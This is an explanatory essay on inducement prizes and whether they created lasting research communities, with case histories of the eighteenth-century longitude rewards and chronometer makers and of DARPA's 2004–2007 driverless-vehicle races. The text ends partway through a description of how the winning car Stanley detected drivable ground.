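# Inducement prizes and whether the research communities they created lasted

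## What inducement prizes are and how to tell whether a research community lasted

An inducement prize is a reward that a sponsor announces in advance, either for reaching a goal nobody has yet reached or for the best entry in a contest. The total money on offer is called the purse. In 1714 the British government offered money for a way to find longitude at sea. Napoleon's government later offered 12,000 francs for a better way to preserve food for its troops, and Charles Lindbergh won $25,000 from Raymond Orteig for his 1927 Atlantic flight. Patents and research grants displaced prizes in the early twentieth century, but prizes came back in the 1990s, and since 2011 an American law has let every federal agency offer them.

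Inducement prizes are still a small part of research funding. The economist Heidi Williams's *Innovation inducement prizes* (2012) cites an estimate of $1 billion to $2 billion for the whole prize sector, compared with the $55 billion that American universities spent on research in 2009. But inducement prizes' share of the value of large purses rose from 3% before 1991 to 78% between 1991 and 2007, according to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that reviewed the evidence for the funder Open Philanthropy.

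Most writing about prizes covers whether somebody won and whether the winning idea was any good, but not what became of the people involved. A sponsor can get the result it paid for and find a few years later that nobody works on the problem any more. A contest can also miss its technical goal but bring together people who carry on with the work. A research community here means a group of people who work on the same problem, read and build on each other's results, and recruit newcomers.

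### Prizes, patents and grants

A recognition prize, such as a Nobel, rewards work already done. Nobody can enter for the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, because the committee does not set a goal in advance. Thomas Kalil distinguished recognition prizes from inducement prizes in *Prizes for Technological Innovation*, a 2006 Hamilton Project paper, and most later authors use the same distinction.

Patents are closer to inducement prizes because they also pay only after success, which is why economists call both "pull" mechanisms, as Williams explains. A patent gives the inventor the sole right to sell an invention for a fixed period. The inventor picks the problem and customers decide what the solution is worth, whereas with a prize the sponsor does both. Modern sponsors mostly let winners keep their patents and treat the prize money as an extra, according to *10 Must-Reads on Prizes*, a guide from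 Challenge Works, a British organisation that has run more than a hundred prizes. In theory, a prize could instead replace the patent, and the invention would pass straight into the public domain. Another related mechanism, the advance market commitment, is a promise to buy a set quantity of a future product at a set price. It pays by the unit and is meant to encourage production more than invention.

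Grants are "push" funding, which pays for effort. The funder chooses a researcher, hands over the money and bears the loss if the project fails. Almost anyone may enter a prize competition, but entrants fund their own work, and most never get their money back.

When Congress told the National Science Foundation, America's main funder of basic research, to try prizes, an expert committee set out their likely strengths and weaknesses in the National Research Council's *Innovation Inducement Prizes at the National Science Foundation* (2007). Contestants would probably share less with each other, at least until the contest ended, while a grant-maker can insist on sharing. Prizes would also put less emphasis than grants on training new researchers, and people without spare money might stay away. But prizes would draw in small firms, informal teams and individuals who would never apply for a grant.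 The committee offered these points as hypotheses because there was so little evidence. If they are right, prizes are better at attracting newcomers to a problem than at getting them to work together.

### The main designs

The committee described two main types of contest. A "first-past-the-post" prize goes to the first team to reach a fixed target, which favours speed. The Ansari X Prize, for instance, offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a craft able to carry three people to an altitude of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. A "best-in-class" prize goes to whoever does best by a set date, so the sponsor can reward quality without guessing in advance how much is achievable. The Pentagon's Wearable Power Prize rewarded the lightest power pack for soldiers, provided it weighed 4 kilograms or less and met an energy requirement in tests, according to the Congressional Research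 Service's *Federally Funded Innovation Inducement Prizes* (2009).

Two other designs keep contestants working longer. In a leaderboard prize, a computer scores each entry on a hidden test and posts the ranking. Entrants then improve their work and submit again, sometimes over several yearly rounds. The Netflix Prize, for an algorithm that predicts which films people will like, ran this way. Staged prizes pay for intermediate progress. NASA's Lunar Lander Challenge paid out $350,000 in 2008 for a first level of simulated moon flight and held back $1.65 million for a second.

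Sponsors freely combine contest formats. The National Research Council generally preferred first-past-the-post contests, but suggested adding smaller best-in-class prizes for intermediate goals and keeping the most ambitious contests open for five to ten years. Its concern was technical progress, but the same choices plausibly affect whether entrants get to know each other, since losing entrants have a reason to come back if there are repeated rounds but not if the contest closes once somebody succeeds.

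### Why sponsors want a community as well as a solution

The report that revived official American interest in prizes came out of a workshop that the National Academy of Engineering convened in 1999. The Congressional Research Service draws five objectives from it: find new or unorthodox ideas, show that a technology is feasible, promote its development and spread, tackle neglected social problems, and educate the public about research. Creating a research community is not a goal in the report, and contestants appear mainly as a source of ideas. One could argue that a technology spreads only if people keep working on it, but this is not stated in the list.

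Agencies added the aim of building research communities after they began running prizes. By 2009 they were telling the Congressional Research Service that contests widened the network of researchers willing to work with them, and the defence research agency DARPA described its robot-car races as an investment in "expanding the community". The National Research Council's criteria for choosing a prize topic included whether competing would encourage new social networks among people, firms and laboratories.

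The idea that prizes create communities was common at a 2019 workshop, whose proceedings the National Academies published as *The Role of Inducement Prizes* (2020). In them, a NASA programme manager credits the agency's contests with creating "a community of experts". Tris Dyson of Nesta Challenges, a British prize organiser, listed three things that Nesta checks after a prize: whether a solution resulted, whether the innovators became more capable, and whether anything changed in the wider "ecosystem". Niki Kittur of Carnegie Mellon University described a contest whose organisers invited the losers to advise the finalists. About 85% were interested, and over 40% joined a rival's team. This is encouraging, but it happened during the contest and is little evidence of whether they were still working together the following year. Workshop participants also used "community of practice" inconsistently,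 sometimes to mean researchers and sometimes the officials who organise prizes.

There are two practical reasons for the aim. First, a winning entry is often only a demonstration. Williams makes this point about the Ansari X Prize, which rewarded proof that private spaceflight was possible and did not require a craft ready for wide use, so someone still had to develop the technology further. Second, much of what losing teams learn is lost if they disband and publish nothing. By NASA's count, twelve teams spent nearly 70,000 hours and the equivalent of $12 million in pursuit of the $2 million Lunar Lander purse. NASA presented this as a bargain, and it was one for the agency's budget, but most of the effort went into entries that did not win.

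### A test for a lasting community

A community has lasted if it is still active five or more years after the prize ended, with money from other sources and with members who never competed. Four questions bring this out:

1. Are people who entered the contest still working on the problem?
2. Have newcomers joined who never competed?
3. Does somebody else now pay, such as a company, a government or a foundation?
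4. Do the people involved have regular meetings, journals or shared tools, such as software and data that anyone in the field can use?

The five-year cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. Five years is about the length of a doctorate and longer than many research grants, so people who are still in the field by then have usually had to find new funding at least once. For prizes that ended less than five years ago, any verdict is provisional.

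Researchers who join after the prize ends are probably the best sign that a community lasted, because they came for the problem when there was no prize money to win. Entrants who stay on may just be finishing what they started. Meetings and websites are the weakest evidence on their own, since a yearly workshop can continue for some time after the interesting work has moved elsewhere.

Sponsors seldom collect this information. The National Research Council proposed early indicators that include the number and variety of contestants, the private money they raise and whether the rules work. The committee acknowledged that such measures are limited, and warned that the first years of a programme are too soon to judge its ultimate goals. NASA's crowdsourcing office follows up one year after a contest. It reported at the 2019 workshop that over 90% of more than 300 challenges had produced usable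 solutions, but this figure doesn't measure whether research communities lasted. Longer follow-up is possible. A doctoral study by Sigurdson, which Rethink Priorities summarises, tracked the co-authors of scientists in DARPA's 2005 race over the following ten years.

The answers point to one of four outcomes. A prize has founded a field if hardly anyone worked on the problem before and a community that passes the test works on it afterwards. It has enlarged an existing field if the community was already there and the contest brought in people, money or tools that stayed. These two are easy to confuse because organisers have good reason to date a field from their own event. In the third outcome, entrants drop the problem but take their skills to a neighbouring subject or a company. A sponsor may fairly count that as a benefit, but it is the hardest to trace because it doesn't produce a conference.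 In the fourth, the contest produces only one-time entries, whose makers stop work when it ends.

Two NASA contests show how little the usual reports help with this sorting. In 2008 sixteen teams brought working machines to a competition for digging up simulated moon soil. Nobody won, but NASA was pleased because it could normally afford only one or two prototypes. The number of prototypes doesn't show whether the teams kept working on the problem afterward. In 2007 an unemployed aerospace engineer won $200,000 for a better astronaut glove, started a company to make spacesuit gloves and found a customer in the private spaceflight industry. The engineer kept working on the problem with money from someone other than NASA, but one firm is not a research community.

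### What makes the judgement hard

If a healthy field exists five years after a contest ends, the prize deserves credit only for the difference between that field and the one that would have existed without the prize. Nobody can directly observe the field without the prize, which is called the counterfactual.

Williams uses the Archon X Prize for Genomics, which was still open in 2012, as an example. It offered $10 million for a method of sequencing 100 human genomes in ten days for less than $10,000 each. If a team had won, it would have been hard to tell whether the prize caused the advance, because several firms were investing in better sequencing before the announcement. The sponsors may well have picked the technology because it looked promising, which investors could also see. Comparing progress before and after the announcement does not help much, since other things changed in the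 meantime. A fair comparison needs similar technologies that were attracting investment at a similar rate but had no prize. Even then, the prize may only have brought forward an advance that was coming anyway.

Claims about communities have the same problem, perhaps to a greater degree. The National Research Council advised sponsors to choose goals that contestants could reach in roughly two to ten years. This is sensible advice for running a contest, but it also steers prizes toward problems that are just becoming tractable, and researchers tend to gather around those whether or not there is a prize. So a prize offered early in a field's growth can appear to have created the field even if it didn't.

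Evaluators have partial remedies. They can compare entrants with similar researchers who did not enter, as Sigurdson did, or compare prizes with other kinds of project. Itad's *Evaluating the results of innovation prizes for development* (2020) compared a group of prizes called Ideas to Impact with projects that had similar aims, to see which gave better value for money. This second kind of comparison helps funders choose between tools, but it does not show what would have happened without any funding. Convincing studies of either kind are scarce. Even Challenge Works, which runs prizes as its business, concedes that robust evidence of their effects is lacking and that the case for them relies heavily on historical examples.

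Another obstacle is that people remember the prizes that worked. In *Inventing Prizes* (2015), the economic historian Zorina Khan argues that people debating prizes keep citing a few "canonical historical anecdotes", including the longitude rewards, and that these may mislead. Using broader samples of inventors and exhibitions in Britain, France and the United States, she finds that prize systems had a number of disadvantages in design and practice. Her strongest example is the Royal Society of Arts, which offered prizes for inventions from the 1750s. *Prestige and Profit*, also by Khan, finds that the society's prizes tended not to be in the areas where important discoveries later came. The society eventually judged its efforts "futile" and began lobbying for stronger patents. However, it had been hostile to patents and most modern sponsors are not, so its experience does not fully apply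 to them. Khan also measures technology rather than research communities, and a disappointing prize could still have introduced people who went on working together.

Modern lists have a similar fault. Williams notes that sponsors had awarded all but a handful of the roughly 200 prizes in a catalogue by the consultancy McKinsey. Rethink Priorities describes that catalogue as a mixture of inducement and recognition prizes, and recognition prizes almost always have a winner, which raises the award rate. NASA, by contrast, listed its Centennial Challenges whether or not anybody had won. Of the six that the Congressional Research Service described in June 2009, three had not yet paid out any prize money.

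## Case history: the longitude rewards and the chronometer makers

The longitude rewards are one of the anecdotes Khan warns about, but they are also among the few prizes with a long and fairly well recorded aftermath. Parliament offered the money in 1714, the clockmaker John Harrison received his final payment in 1773, and the board that administered the rewards operated until 1828. By then other makers had built businesses selling marine chronometers, which Harrison had shown to be possible.

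### Finding longitude at sea

Sailors can find their latitude, the position north or south of the equator, from the height of the Sun or a star above the horizon. To find their longitude, the position east or west, they can compare local time with the time at a known place such as Greenwich. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so noon comes an hour later for every 15 degrees a ship sails west. If the Sun is highest over the ship when it is three in the afternoon in Greenwich, the ship is 45 degrees west. A navigator can observe local noon, but knowing the time in Greenwich is harder.

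One way to find longitude at sea is to carry a clock set to Greenwich time. An hour corresponds to 15 degrees of longitude, so a clock that is four minutes wrong puts the ship one degree out. At the equator a degree is 60 geographical miles, or about 111 kilometres, so each second of error shifts the ship's calculated position by a quarter of a mile. To keep the error within half a degree after a six-week voyage, the clock can stray by no more than two minutes, which is under three seconds a day. A navigator who knows the clock's rate can correct for a steady gain or loss. Changes in the rate are harder to correct for, and they are likely to be frequent on a rolling ship bound for the tropics.

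The other method is to use the Moon as the clock. The Moon moves against the stars by roughly half a degree an hour. Astronomers can calculate in advance its angle from a given star at each hour of Greenwich time, and a navigator who measures that angle can look up the time. This lunar-distance method needs no special clock, but an error of a sixtieth of a degree in the angle makes the time wrong by about two minutes and the longitude by about half a degree. It also requires accurate tables of the Moon's motion, which nobody had in 1714.

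Most sailors used neither method and relied on dead reckoning, a record of the courses they had steered and the distances they had covered. *The History of the Chronometer* (Gould, 1921) describes the harm this could do. In 1741 Commodore George Anson, whose crew was dying of scurvy, reached the latitude of the island of Juan Fernandez without knowing whether the island lay east or west. He sailed west to within a few hours of it, wrongly turned back east, sailed as far as Chile, and then had to cross the same water again.

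Clock-based and Moon-based methods of finding longitude later competed for the same money, but navigators used them together. *Chronometers, charts, charisma* (Schaffer, 2014) explains that on James Cook's Pacific voyages, the navigator went by dead reckoning for a few days at a time, took a fix with the sea clock every few weeks, and periodically used the Moon to reset the clock.

### The 1714 Act

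Before Britain offered a reward for longitude, Philip II of Spain had promised 100,000 crowns in 1598 and the Dutch government 30,000 soon afterwards, but Gould believed that only the British reward was ever collected. The British offer began with William Whiston and Humphry Ditton, who wanted payment for their own scheme. Ships moored along the trade routes would fire shells timed to burst at 6,440 feet, and passing navigators would use the delay between flash and bang to work out their distance from the ship. Parliament consulted Isaac Newton, who listed several known methods, including the clock, as sound in theory but hard to carry out. Parliament then decided to pay for accuracy, whatever the method.

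Royal Museums Greenwich's *Longitude Act 3* transcribes the three levels of reward. The last column converts each limit into clock error.

| Reward | Largest error in longitude | In geographical miles | As clock error |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 1 degree | 60 | 4 minutes |
| £15,000 | two-thirds of a degree | 40 | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| £20,000 | half a degree | 30 | 2 minutes |

The top longitude reward was worth more than 600 years of a skilled tradesman's wages, according to *Book spotlight* (2025), an article from the American Institute of Physics.

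*Finding latitude in longitude* (Baker, 2014) sets out the conditions for payment, which were less clear than the table. Parliament named 24 Commissioners as judges. Half of a reward was due once they agreed that the method would keep ships safe within 80 miles of the shore, and the other half after a successful voyage to the West Indies. The Commissioners could also give smaller rewards for useful methods that missed the limits. If five of them thought a proposal promising, they could have the Navy release up to £2,000 in total for trials, so the Act provided a small grant fund as well as a very large prize.

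For two decades the Commissioners did not use the fund. Parliament had given them no staff or office, and they did not meet as a group until 1737. Inventors kept taking their ideas to the Astronomer Royal, the Royal Society or the Admiralty. Baker nonetheless credits the Act with reviving interest in longitude in Britain and the rest of Europe. Much of that interest went into schemes already circulating before 1714, and some went into perpetual motion and squaring the circle, which many people wrongly believed were part of the longitude problem.

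### Harrison and the Board of Longitude

Harrison was a carpenter who had taught himself clockmaking. In about 1730 he went to London to look for money, and the Astronomer Royal, Edmond Halley, advised him to try other sources before approaching the Commissioners, according to MacTutor's *English attack on the Longitude Problem*. The clockmaker George Graham lent him money without interest or security. Harrison finished his first sea clock, now known as H1, in 1735 and took it to Lisbon and back on naval ships. On the way home he correctly identified the first land in sight as the Lizard, when the captain's reckoning was more than a degree out. The outward leg may have gone much worse, as History Today's *Longitude* describes documents that record a very large error on arrival in Lisbon. Such an error would help to explain why Harrison spent the next 24 years on further research instead of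 claiming the reward.

The Commissioners held their first meeting because of this clock. They gave Harrison £500 and asked for another clock, smaller if possible. More payments of £500 followed at intervals, but Gould notes that Harrison still struggled to live, and that the Commissioners later deducted the payments from his reward. In effect, the payments were advances on the prize. Cambridge University Library's *Papers of the Board of Longitude* describes minutes that show more than two decades of open cooperation between Harrison and the Commissioners before the quarrel of the 1760s.

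Harrison's successful timekeeper, H4, was a watch about five inches across, completed in 1759. He had given up the huge balances of his earlier machines. A small spring, which the mainspring rewound eight times a minute, kept the driving force nearly constant. A riveted strip of brass and steel bent as the temperature changed and adjusted the balance spring to compensate.

Two sea trials followed. Gould, in an account that the *Naval Historical Review* printed in 1995, puts H4's error on arrival in Jamaica in January 1762 at five seconds, or little more than a mile, after correction for the watch's declared rate. The Board of Longitude, as people had begun to call the Commissioners, advanced £2,500 but demanded a second trial. On the 1764 voyage to Barbados the error was 39.2 seconds, or 9.8 miles, less than a third of what the top reward allowed.

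After the Barbados trial, the argument was mostly about whether other makers could copy the watch. In 1765 Parliament passed a new Act on the Board's advice. Harrison would get £10,000 for explaining how the watch worked, and the rest, minus earlier payments, once other makers had shown they could produce similar timekeepers. The Harrisons replied that they had already met the terms of 1714 and that the Board was changing the rules. Larcum Kendall, another watchmaker, took two years to build the copy that Cook carried to the Pacific, and it cost £450. Harrison finally obtained the second half of the reward in 1773 by appealing to George III.

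In the popular version, which owes much to Dava Sobel's bestseller *Longitude* (1995), a humble craftsman solves the problem and the Board's astronomers, led by Nevil Maskelyne, cheat him because they prefer the lunar method. Maskelyne had tested that method at sea and joined the Board as Astronomer Royal in 1765. In *Law and Longitude* (2009), the law professor Jonathan Siegel considers how a court might have ruled and concludes that the Board read the statute reasonably and was not improperly biased against clocks.

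The Board's reading of the old Act seems reasonable. Parliament wanted a method that was "practicable and useful at sea", and one expensive watch that perhaps only one family could make was arguably not yet a method. But Parliament had also said that the second half of the reward was due after a successful voyage to the West Indies, and Harrison had a fair case that H4 had made two. The later legislation is harder to defend than the Board's reading, since Harrison had worked for some thirty years under one set of terms and then had to satisfy another. Still, the Board's insistence on disclosure was useful to every other watchmaker, because Harrison could have kept his methods secret if it had paid him in full in 1762.

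### Cheaper chronometers

Kendall's copy proved that a second craftsman could build the watch, but at £450 apiece few ships would have carried one. Other makers brought the cost down. John Arnold supplied three timekeepers for Cook's second voyage in 1772, but they performed poorly. He then simplified the design and cut the price considerably, according to Grace's Guide, a history of British industry, and took out patents in 1775 and 1782. Thomas Earnshaw simplified the design further. His chronometers of the 1790s differ little from those of the mid-twentieth century, according to Royal Museums Greenwich, and ordinary workshops could reproduce them.

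The Board also paid these makers, but under an Act of 1774 that cut the rewards and tightened the tests. It relied increasingly on trials on land at Greenwich, with a few long voyages. *Time Trials* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) describes two bitter disputes that followed. The first, over the watchmaker Thomas Mudge, damaged the Board's authority in Parliament. The second was between Earnshaw and the Arnolds. Earnshaw claimed that Arnold's 1782 patent covered an escapement (the part that releases the clock's power in regular beats) that Arnold had seen in another maker's shop rather than invented.

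In 1804 the Board ordered each side to make a scale model, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Model of Earnshaw's escapement*, and it eventually gave £3,000 to both. Historians still argue over who had the idea first. In 1806 the Board published Earnshaw and Arnold's *Explanations of time-keepers*, a manual containing both makers' designs that any watchmaker could buy. This probably mattered more to the rest of the trade than who had the idea first.

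Demand grew slowly. In the early nineteenth century many captains still could not afford a chronometer and had to borrow one from the Board or the Navy. The East India Company bought its own and moved them from ship to ship. *The Marine Chronometer After Harrison*, an article on a website about antique watches, says that in 1800 the Royal Navy had almost no chronometers, no standard for judging them and nobody responsible for repairs. The state only later set up regular trials, with annual reports and a scoring formula. The article isn't a scholarly source, but its account fits the complaints about price. The device worked, but for roughly forty years after H4 the trade lacked a large, dependable customer.

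### The Board as a standing funder

While the makers competed, the Board took on a role that nobody had planned in 1714. From the 1760s it met regularly, employed a secretary and paid for work on longitude by any method. Papers at Cambridge University Library show that, under the 1765 Act, it rewarded the German astronomer Tobias Mayer for tables of the Moon's motion and the mathematician Leonhard Euler for related work. Mayer had died, so his widow Mary asked for the money. Maskelyne used the tables to start the *Nautical Almanac*, an annual book of predicted positions of the Moon, and the Board hired people to do the calculations. The *Almanac* made the lunar method usable for navigators who could not have worked out the Moon's position themselves. It is still published today.

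The Board also paid for coastal surveys, astronomers on voyages of exploration, better glass for telescopes and rewards for Arctic navigation. In 1822 it backed a new observatory at the Cape of Good Hope. Gould puts its total spending at £101,000. Schaffer estimates that about a third of this went on rewards, of which Harrison received the largest share. The rest went on publications, expeditions and other work, and this spending looks much more like a research agency's than a prize fund's.

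Parliament abolished the Board in 1828. According to Cambridge University Library, a small committee under the Admiralty, made up of Thomas Young, Michael Faraday and Edward Sabine, took over its role of giving scientific advice. The Admiralty also took over the *Almanac* and the testing of chronometers, so the government went on paying for the work.

### Who entered the field, and who patented

Burton and Nicholas (2017), in *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude*, assembled a dataset of marine chronometer inventors to study who entered the field and who took out patents, whereas most accounts follow a handful of famous makers. The Board allowed winners to hold patents, so inventors could pursue both rewards. Many did, and the propensity to patent was high. Burton and Nicholas argue that the prize drew in key inventors, that the Board's progress payments let them invest in research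 with great social value, and that patents led them to disclose what they had learned. They conclude that prizes and patents worked better together than either would have alone.

In an earlier version, *Prizes, Patents and the Search for Longitude*, Nicholas (2015) found that the timing of the Board's payments had no systematic influence on whether other inventors took up chronometers or filed patents. The two versions are compatible, since money can keep Harrison at work for another five years without attracting anyone new. But the payments then look like support for people already working on the problem, and the evidence that the prize drew people in comes from the "key inventors" rather than a general pattern.

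Nicholas also found that patenting rose after the Board closed in 1828, as makers refined the chronometer step by step. This is the best evidence that a community lasted, because those makers were working for customers. Arnold and Earnshaw could still hope for money from the Board, so their work doesn't show that people would have continued without it. However, British patenting grew in many industries during the nineteenth century, so part of the rise may have had nothing to do with longitude.

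The chronometer makers pass the previous section's test. Newcomers joined, the Navy and shipping companies paid, and the makers shared published designs and regular trials. They were competing businesses more than researchers, and they fought over credit, but they built on each other's work. The rewards enlarged a field that already existed. Christiaan Huygens had built sea clocks in about 1662, Henry Sully had presented one in Paris in 1724, and London had a large watchmaking trade. Conservators repairing H1 in 2008 and 2009 found that other craftsmen had made some of its parts.

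### Did the prize do it?

The innovation historian Anton Howes thinks sponsors, including those who revived the Longitude Prize name in 2014, have learned the wrong lesson from this history. In *Why innovation prizes fail* (2022), an essay in the magazine Works in Progress, he argues that prizes are good for refining existing ideas but poor at producing revolutionary ones. Inventors already knew the main methods in 1714 and needed money to make them work. The £20,000 prize attracted more than a hundred poor proposals and no serious contender for 23 years. Mayer, whose tables made the lunar method practical, was born nine years after the Act and wrote to Britain only because friends kept urging him to. In Howes's view, the Board succeeded once it began to act like a grant-maker, with Harrison as its first grantee.

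Howes is right that the ideas were old. The mathematician Gemma Frisius had proposed the clock method in 1530. But for more than two centuries nobody, including Huygens, could build the clock it required, and calling H4 a refinement uses the word very loosely. If it covers every invention whose principle somebody had already described, very few inventions count as revolutions. It is easier to defend a narrower version of the claim, that Parliament could write a clear test because it understood what a solution would have to do, and that a sponsor without that understanding would struggle to write one.

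The contrast between prize and grants is also less sharp than Howes suggests. Parliament created both in the same Act, and the Board deducted its earlier payments to Harrison from his final reward, so the grants were in effect advances on the prize. Burton and Nicholas's finding about key inventors counts against the view that the large reward had no effect. Harrison is harder to use as evidence for either side, because he had been working on clocks for over a decade before he approached the Commissioners, and nobody can say whether he would have started making marine timekeepers without the reward.

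The evidence on the trade that followed, though, favours Howes. Harrison's £20,000 paid for a watch that few shipowners could afford. Chronometers became common because makers who received far smaller rewards designed cheaper ones and could sell them under patent, because drawings were published, and because the navy eventually tested and bought the instruments. The long wait is also relevant to how sponsors run prizes now. Even under the ten-year limit the National Research Council had in mind for the most ambitious contests, the longitude contest would have closed in 1724, about a decade before Harrison finished H1.

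## Case history: the DARPA road races and autonomous driving

DARPA, the American defence research agency, held races for driverless vehicles in March 2004, October 2005 and November 2007. It had a winner nineteen months after the first race, while the longitude contest took decades to produce one. In a retrospective by DARPA (2014), the agency's liaison to the Marine Corps said ten years after the first race that the event had "created a community of innovators".

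Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, and veterans of the races founded or staffed many of the companies behind them. But self-driving cars had been on public roads for more than a decade before the first race, so DARPA does not deserve all the credit.

### Autonomous driving before 2004

In the late 1980s the computers needed to steer a vehicle filled much of a van. Ernst Dickmanns, an engineer at the German armed forces' university in Munich, used a van with its own generator in the back. *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving* (Dickmanns, 2021) recounts how his work grew through a partnership with the carmaker Daimler-Benz in PROMETHEUS, a research programme shared by European car companies and universities. By 1994 the equipment fitted into a saloon car, and two Mercedes equipped with it drove in ordinary three-lane traffic near Paris at up to 130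 km/h. They tracked up to five other vehicles at a time and changed lanes by themselves once the safety driver approved.

The software kept a running model of the road and the vehicles on it. It predicted where their edges should appear in the next camera image, compared the prediction with the actual image, and used the error to correct the model. It didn't need to store earlier images, which helped greatly on the slow processors of the time.

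In 1995 one of the cars set out from Munich for Odense in Denmark. It drove more than 1,600 kilometres without human help, about 95% of the distance it attempted. Its longest unbroken stretch was nearly 160 kilometres. The car could not cope with roadworks. German road crews mark temporary lanes in yellow, and in the car's black-and-white images the yellow lines looked the same as the white ones they overrode.

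That July two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, rode across America in a minivan, Navlab 5. The van steered itself for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles to San Diego, according to the university's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015). It was less independent than the German car because the researchers worked the throttle and brake (Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute, *Navlab 5*). Dickmanns names further German teams, and researchers had been meeting at a yearly symposium on intelligent vehicles since 1992, although Jochem remembers "basically two groups in the world" at the time.

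DARPA funded research on autonomous driving before it held the road races. *AVCS Research at Carnegie Mellon University*, a summary of the university's first ten years of work in the field, credits the agency's Unmanned Ground Vehicle programme. By the time of that summary, the university's vehicles could drive more than 90 miles on public roads without intervention.

The largest civilian effort in America tried to automate the highway as well as the car. A 1991 law required the Department of Transportation to have an automated road or test track running by 1997. The department set up a consortium of nine organisations, including General Motors and Carnegie Mellon, with an original budget of $202 million over seven years. In August 1997 the consortium staged a demonstration in San Diego. Carnegie Mellon demonstrated two fully automated cars, a partly automated one and two automated city buses,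 which changed lanes and detected obstacles, as Thorpe, Jochem and Pomerleau (1997) describe in *The 1997 Automated Highway Free Agent Demonstration*.

The department was already losing interest. It had committed about $72 million since 1993, according to *Surface Transportation* (1997), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. Officials told the auditors that there was virtually no support within the administration for research that might take 20 or 30 years to produce benefits. State highway agencies also had more immediate uses for their money. The department withdrew its funding within months of the demonstration. An outside review, the Transportation Research Board's *National Automated Highway System Research Program* (1998), agreed with the decision, mainly because nobody could realistically choose a national design in seven years. The successor programme concentrated on collision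 warnings and other aids for human drivers, and its first $12.7 million in grants went to projects with truck makers, WardsAuto reported.

In Germany, Dickmanns and Daimler parted in 1996, and the carmaker stopped funding his work on a fully self-driving car. Roos, on history.com, says Daimler lost interest. Dickmanns says Daimler wanted simple driver-assistance systems with fixed cameras, while he wanted a general vision system that could also handle unmarked roads, and that he found American defence partners for it.

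The military, however, was still funding research on robot vehicles. *DARPA FCS unmanned ground vehicle research initiatives* (2002) describes two off-road programmes that DARPA and the Army began in 2001. DARPA's budget line for land warfare rose from $129 million in 2001 to $182 million in 2003, though it covered far more than driving. Clinton Kelly, who had worked on a National Research Council study of Army robots, still complained of insufficient funding and a lack of attention to whole systems in an article published by AFCEA, a military electronics association. So by 2004 American road research had largely narrowed to driver assistance, and most of the money for full autonomy went to off-road military work.

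### The three races

A defence law for the 2001 fiscal year set a goal that a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. DARPA decided to pursue that goal using its new authority to award prizes.

| | March 2004 | October 2005 | November 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | 60 miles in a mock city |
| Time limit | 10 hours | 10 hours | 6 hours |
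| Prizes | $1 million | $2 million | $2 million, $1 million and $500,000 |
| Applicants | 106 | 195 | 89 |
| Vehicles in the final | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Finishers | None | 5, of which 4 within the limit | 6 |

The prize in the desert races was for the fastest vehicle to complete the course within the time limit without human control. For the 2004 race, DARPA picked 25 finalists from the applicants, and 15 made it through the trials to the start line, according to *DARPA Grand Challenge*. Route Fifty's *Online Extra* (2004) counted only 13 that set off, which is consistent with other accounts of vehicles that never moved. Sandstorm, a Humvee from Carnegie Mellon, performed best, covering about 7 miles. Nobody won the prize, and DARPA announced the next race the following day.

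For 2005 the agency doubled the prize and screened entrants more thoroughly. It judged 136 videos, visited 118 teams and brought 43 to a speedway for eight days of trials. Teams learned the exact route two hours before they started. Stanley, a Volkswagen from Stanford University, won in 6 hours and 53 minutes, and Carnegie Mellon's two vehicles came second and third. Gray Team, from Metairie, Louisiana, came fourth with backing from an insurance company and without a famous robotics laboratory. The fifth finisher, a huge Oshkosh truck named TerraMax, idled overnight in the desert and completed the course the next day.

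In its report to Congress, DARPA (2006) put the cost of running the event at $7.8 million, nearly four times the prize. It also recorded that 35 of the 195 applicants were returning teams and 160 were new. About two-thirds of the 106 applicants from 2004 had therefore dropped out within a year, at least as recognisable teams. The first race was much better at attracting new teams to the second than at retaining its own applicants.

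The third race, the Urban Challenge, was only partly a prize contest. DARPA (2006) offered entrants two routes. On Track A, teams could propose work in return for up to $1 million each in development money. DARPA chose eleven, including Carnegie Mellon, Stanford, Cornell, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the California Institute of Technology (Shuldiner, 2006). Another 78 teams applied on Track B, without this support. DARPA had thus promised up to $11 million in advance, three times the eventual purse of $3.5 million. The teams that finished first and second both came from Track A. The Board of Longitude had similarly advanced money to Harrison, but unlike DARPA, it deducted the advances from the prize.

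For a few months there was no cash prize, because Congress had declined to renew DARPA's authority to give one, and the agency planned to hand out trophies instead. Princeton University's team wondered on its website how this would affect the number of entrants (PAVE, *Eleven Teams Receive Track A Grants, Prize Authority Revoked*). In December 2006 a senior Pentagon official approved the cash after all (The Register, 2006). By then the 78 unfunded teams had already applied, though some had probably done so before they heard that the cash had been withdrawn. The total number of applicants was less than half that of 2005, but the course was also much harder. This is weak evidence that many teams would have competed for a trophy alone.

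The final took place on a disused air force base in Victorville, California, where about 30 cars with human drivers provided traffic. According to Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007), 150 DARPA officials judged the trials and final with copies of the California driver handbook. Carnegie Mellon's Boss, a Chevrolet Tahoe, finished in just over four hours. Stanford's car finished 19 minutes later by DARPA's timing, and Virginia Tech took third prize. The event's total budget was about $30 million, according to New Equipment Digest (2017), which interviewed many of the participants.

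### How the cars improved

DARPA told Congress that all the vehicles in the 2005 race were mechanically capable of finishing, so the contest was largely about software. The main problem was telling drivable ground from everything else.

Stanley had five laser scanners, or lidars, on its roof. Each measured distance by timing how long a pulse of light took to bounce back, and swept a line across the ground ahead. As the car moved forward, the software assembled these lines into a map of the terrain. An abrupt change in height between neighbouring points probably meant a rock or a ditch. According to *DARPA Grand Challenge at 21* (Buntz, 2025), the scanners had a range of only 30 to 40 metres, which is short for a fast-moving car.

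A camera can see further than Stanley's lasers could, but an image alone doesn't show whether a brown patch is road or rock. The car's software took the patch of ground that the lasers had just found to be flat, learned its colours in the camera image and looked for the same colours further ahead. If the road seemed to continue, the car could keep its speed. The software repeated this constantly, so it adjusted when the surface changed from gravel to dry lake bed, and nobody had to program in a description of a desert road.

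The cars also could not rely on satellite positions alone. On a cliff-edged mountain pass near the end of the course, DARPA's listed route did not quite match the road. A car that followed the coordinates exactly could have gone over the edge, so Stanley's planning software kept shifting the car's path sideways towards safer ground.

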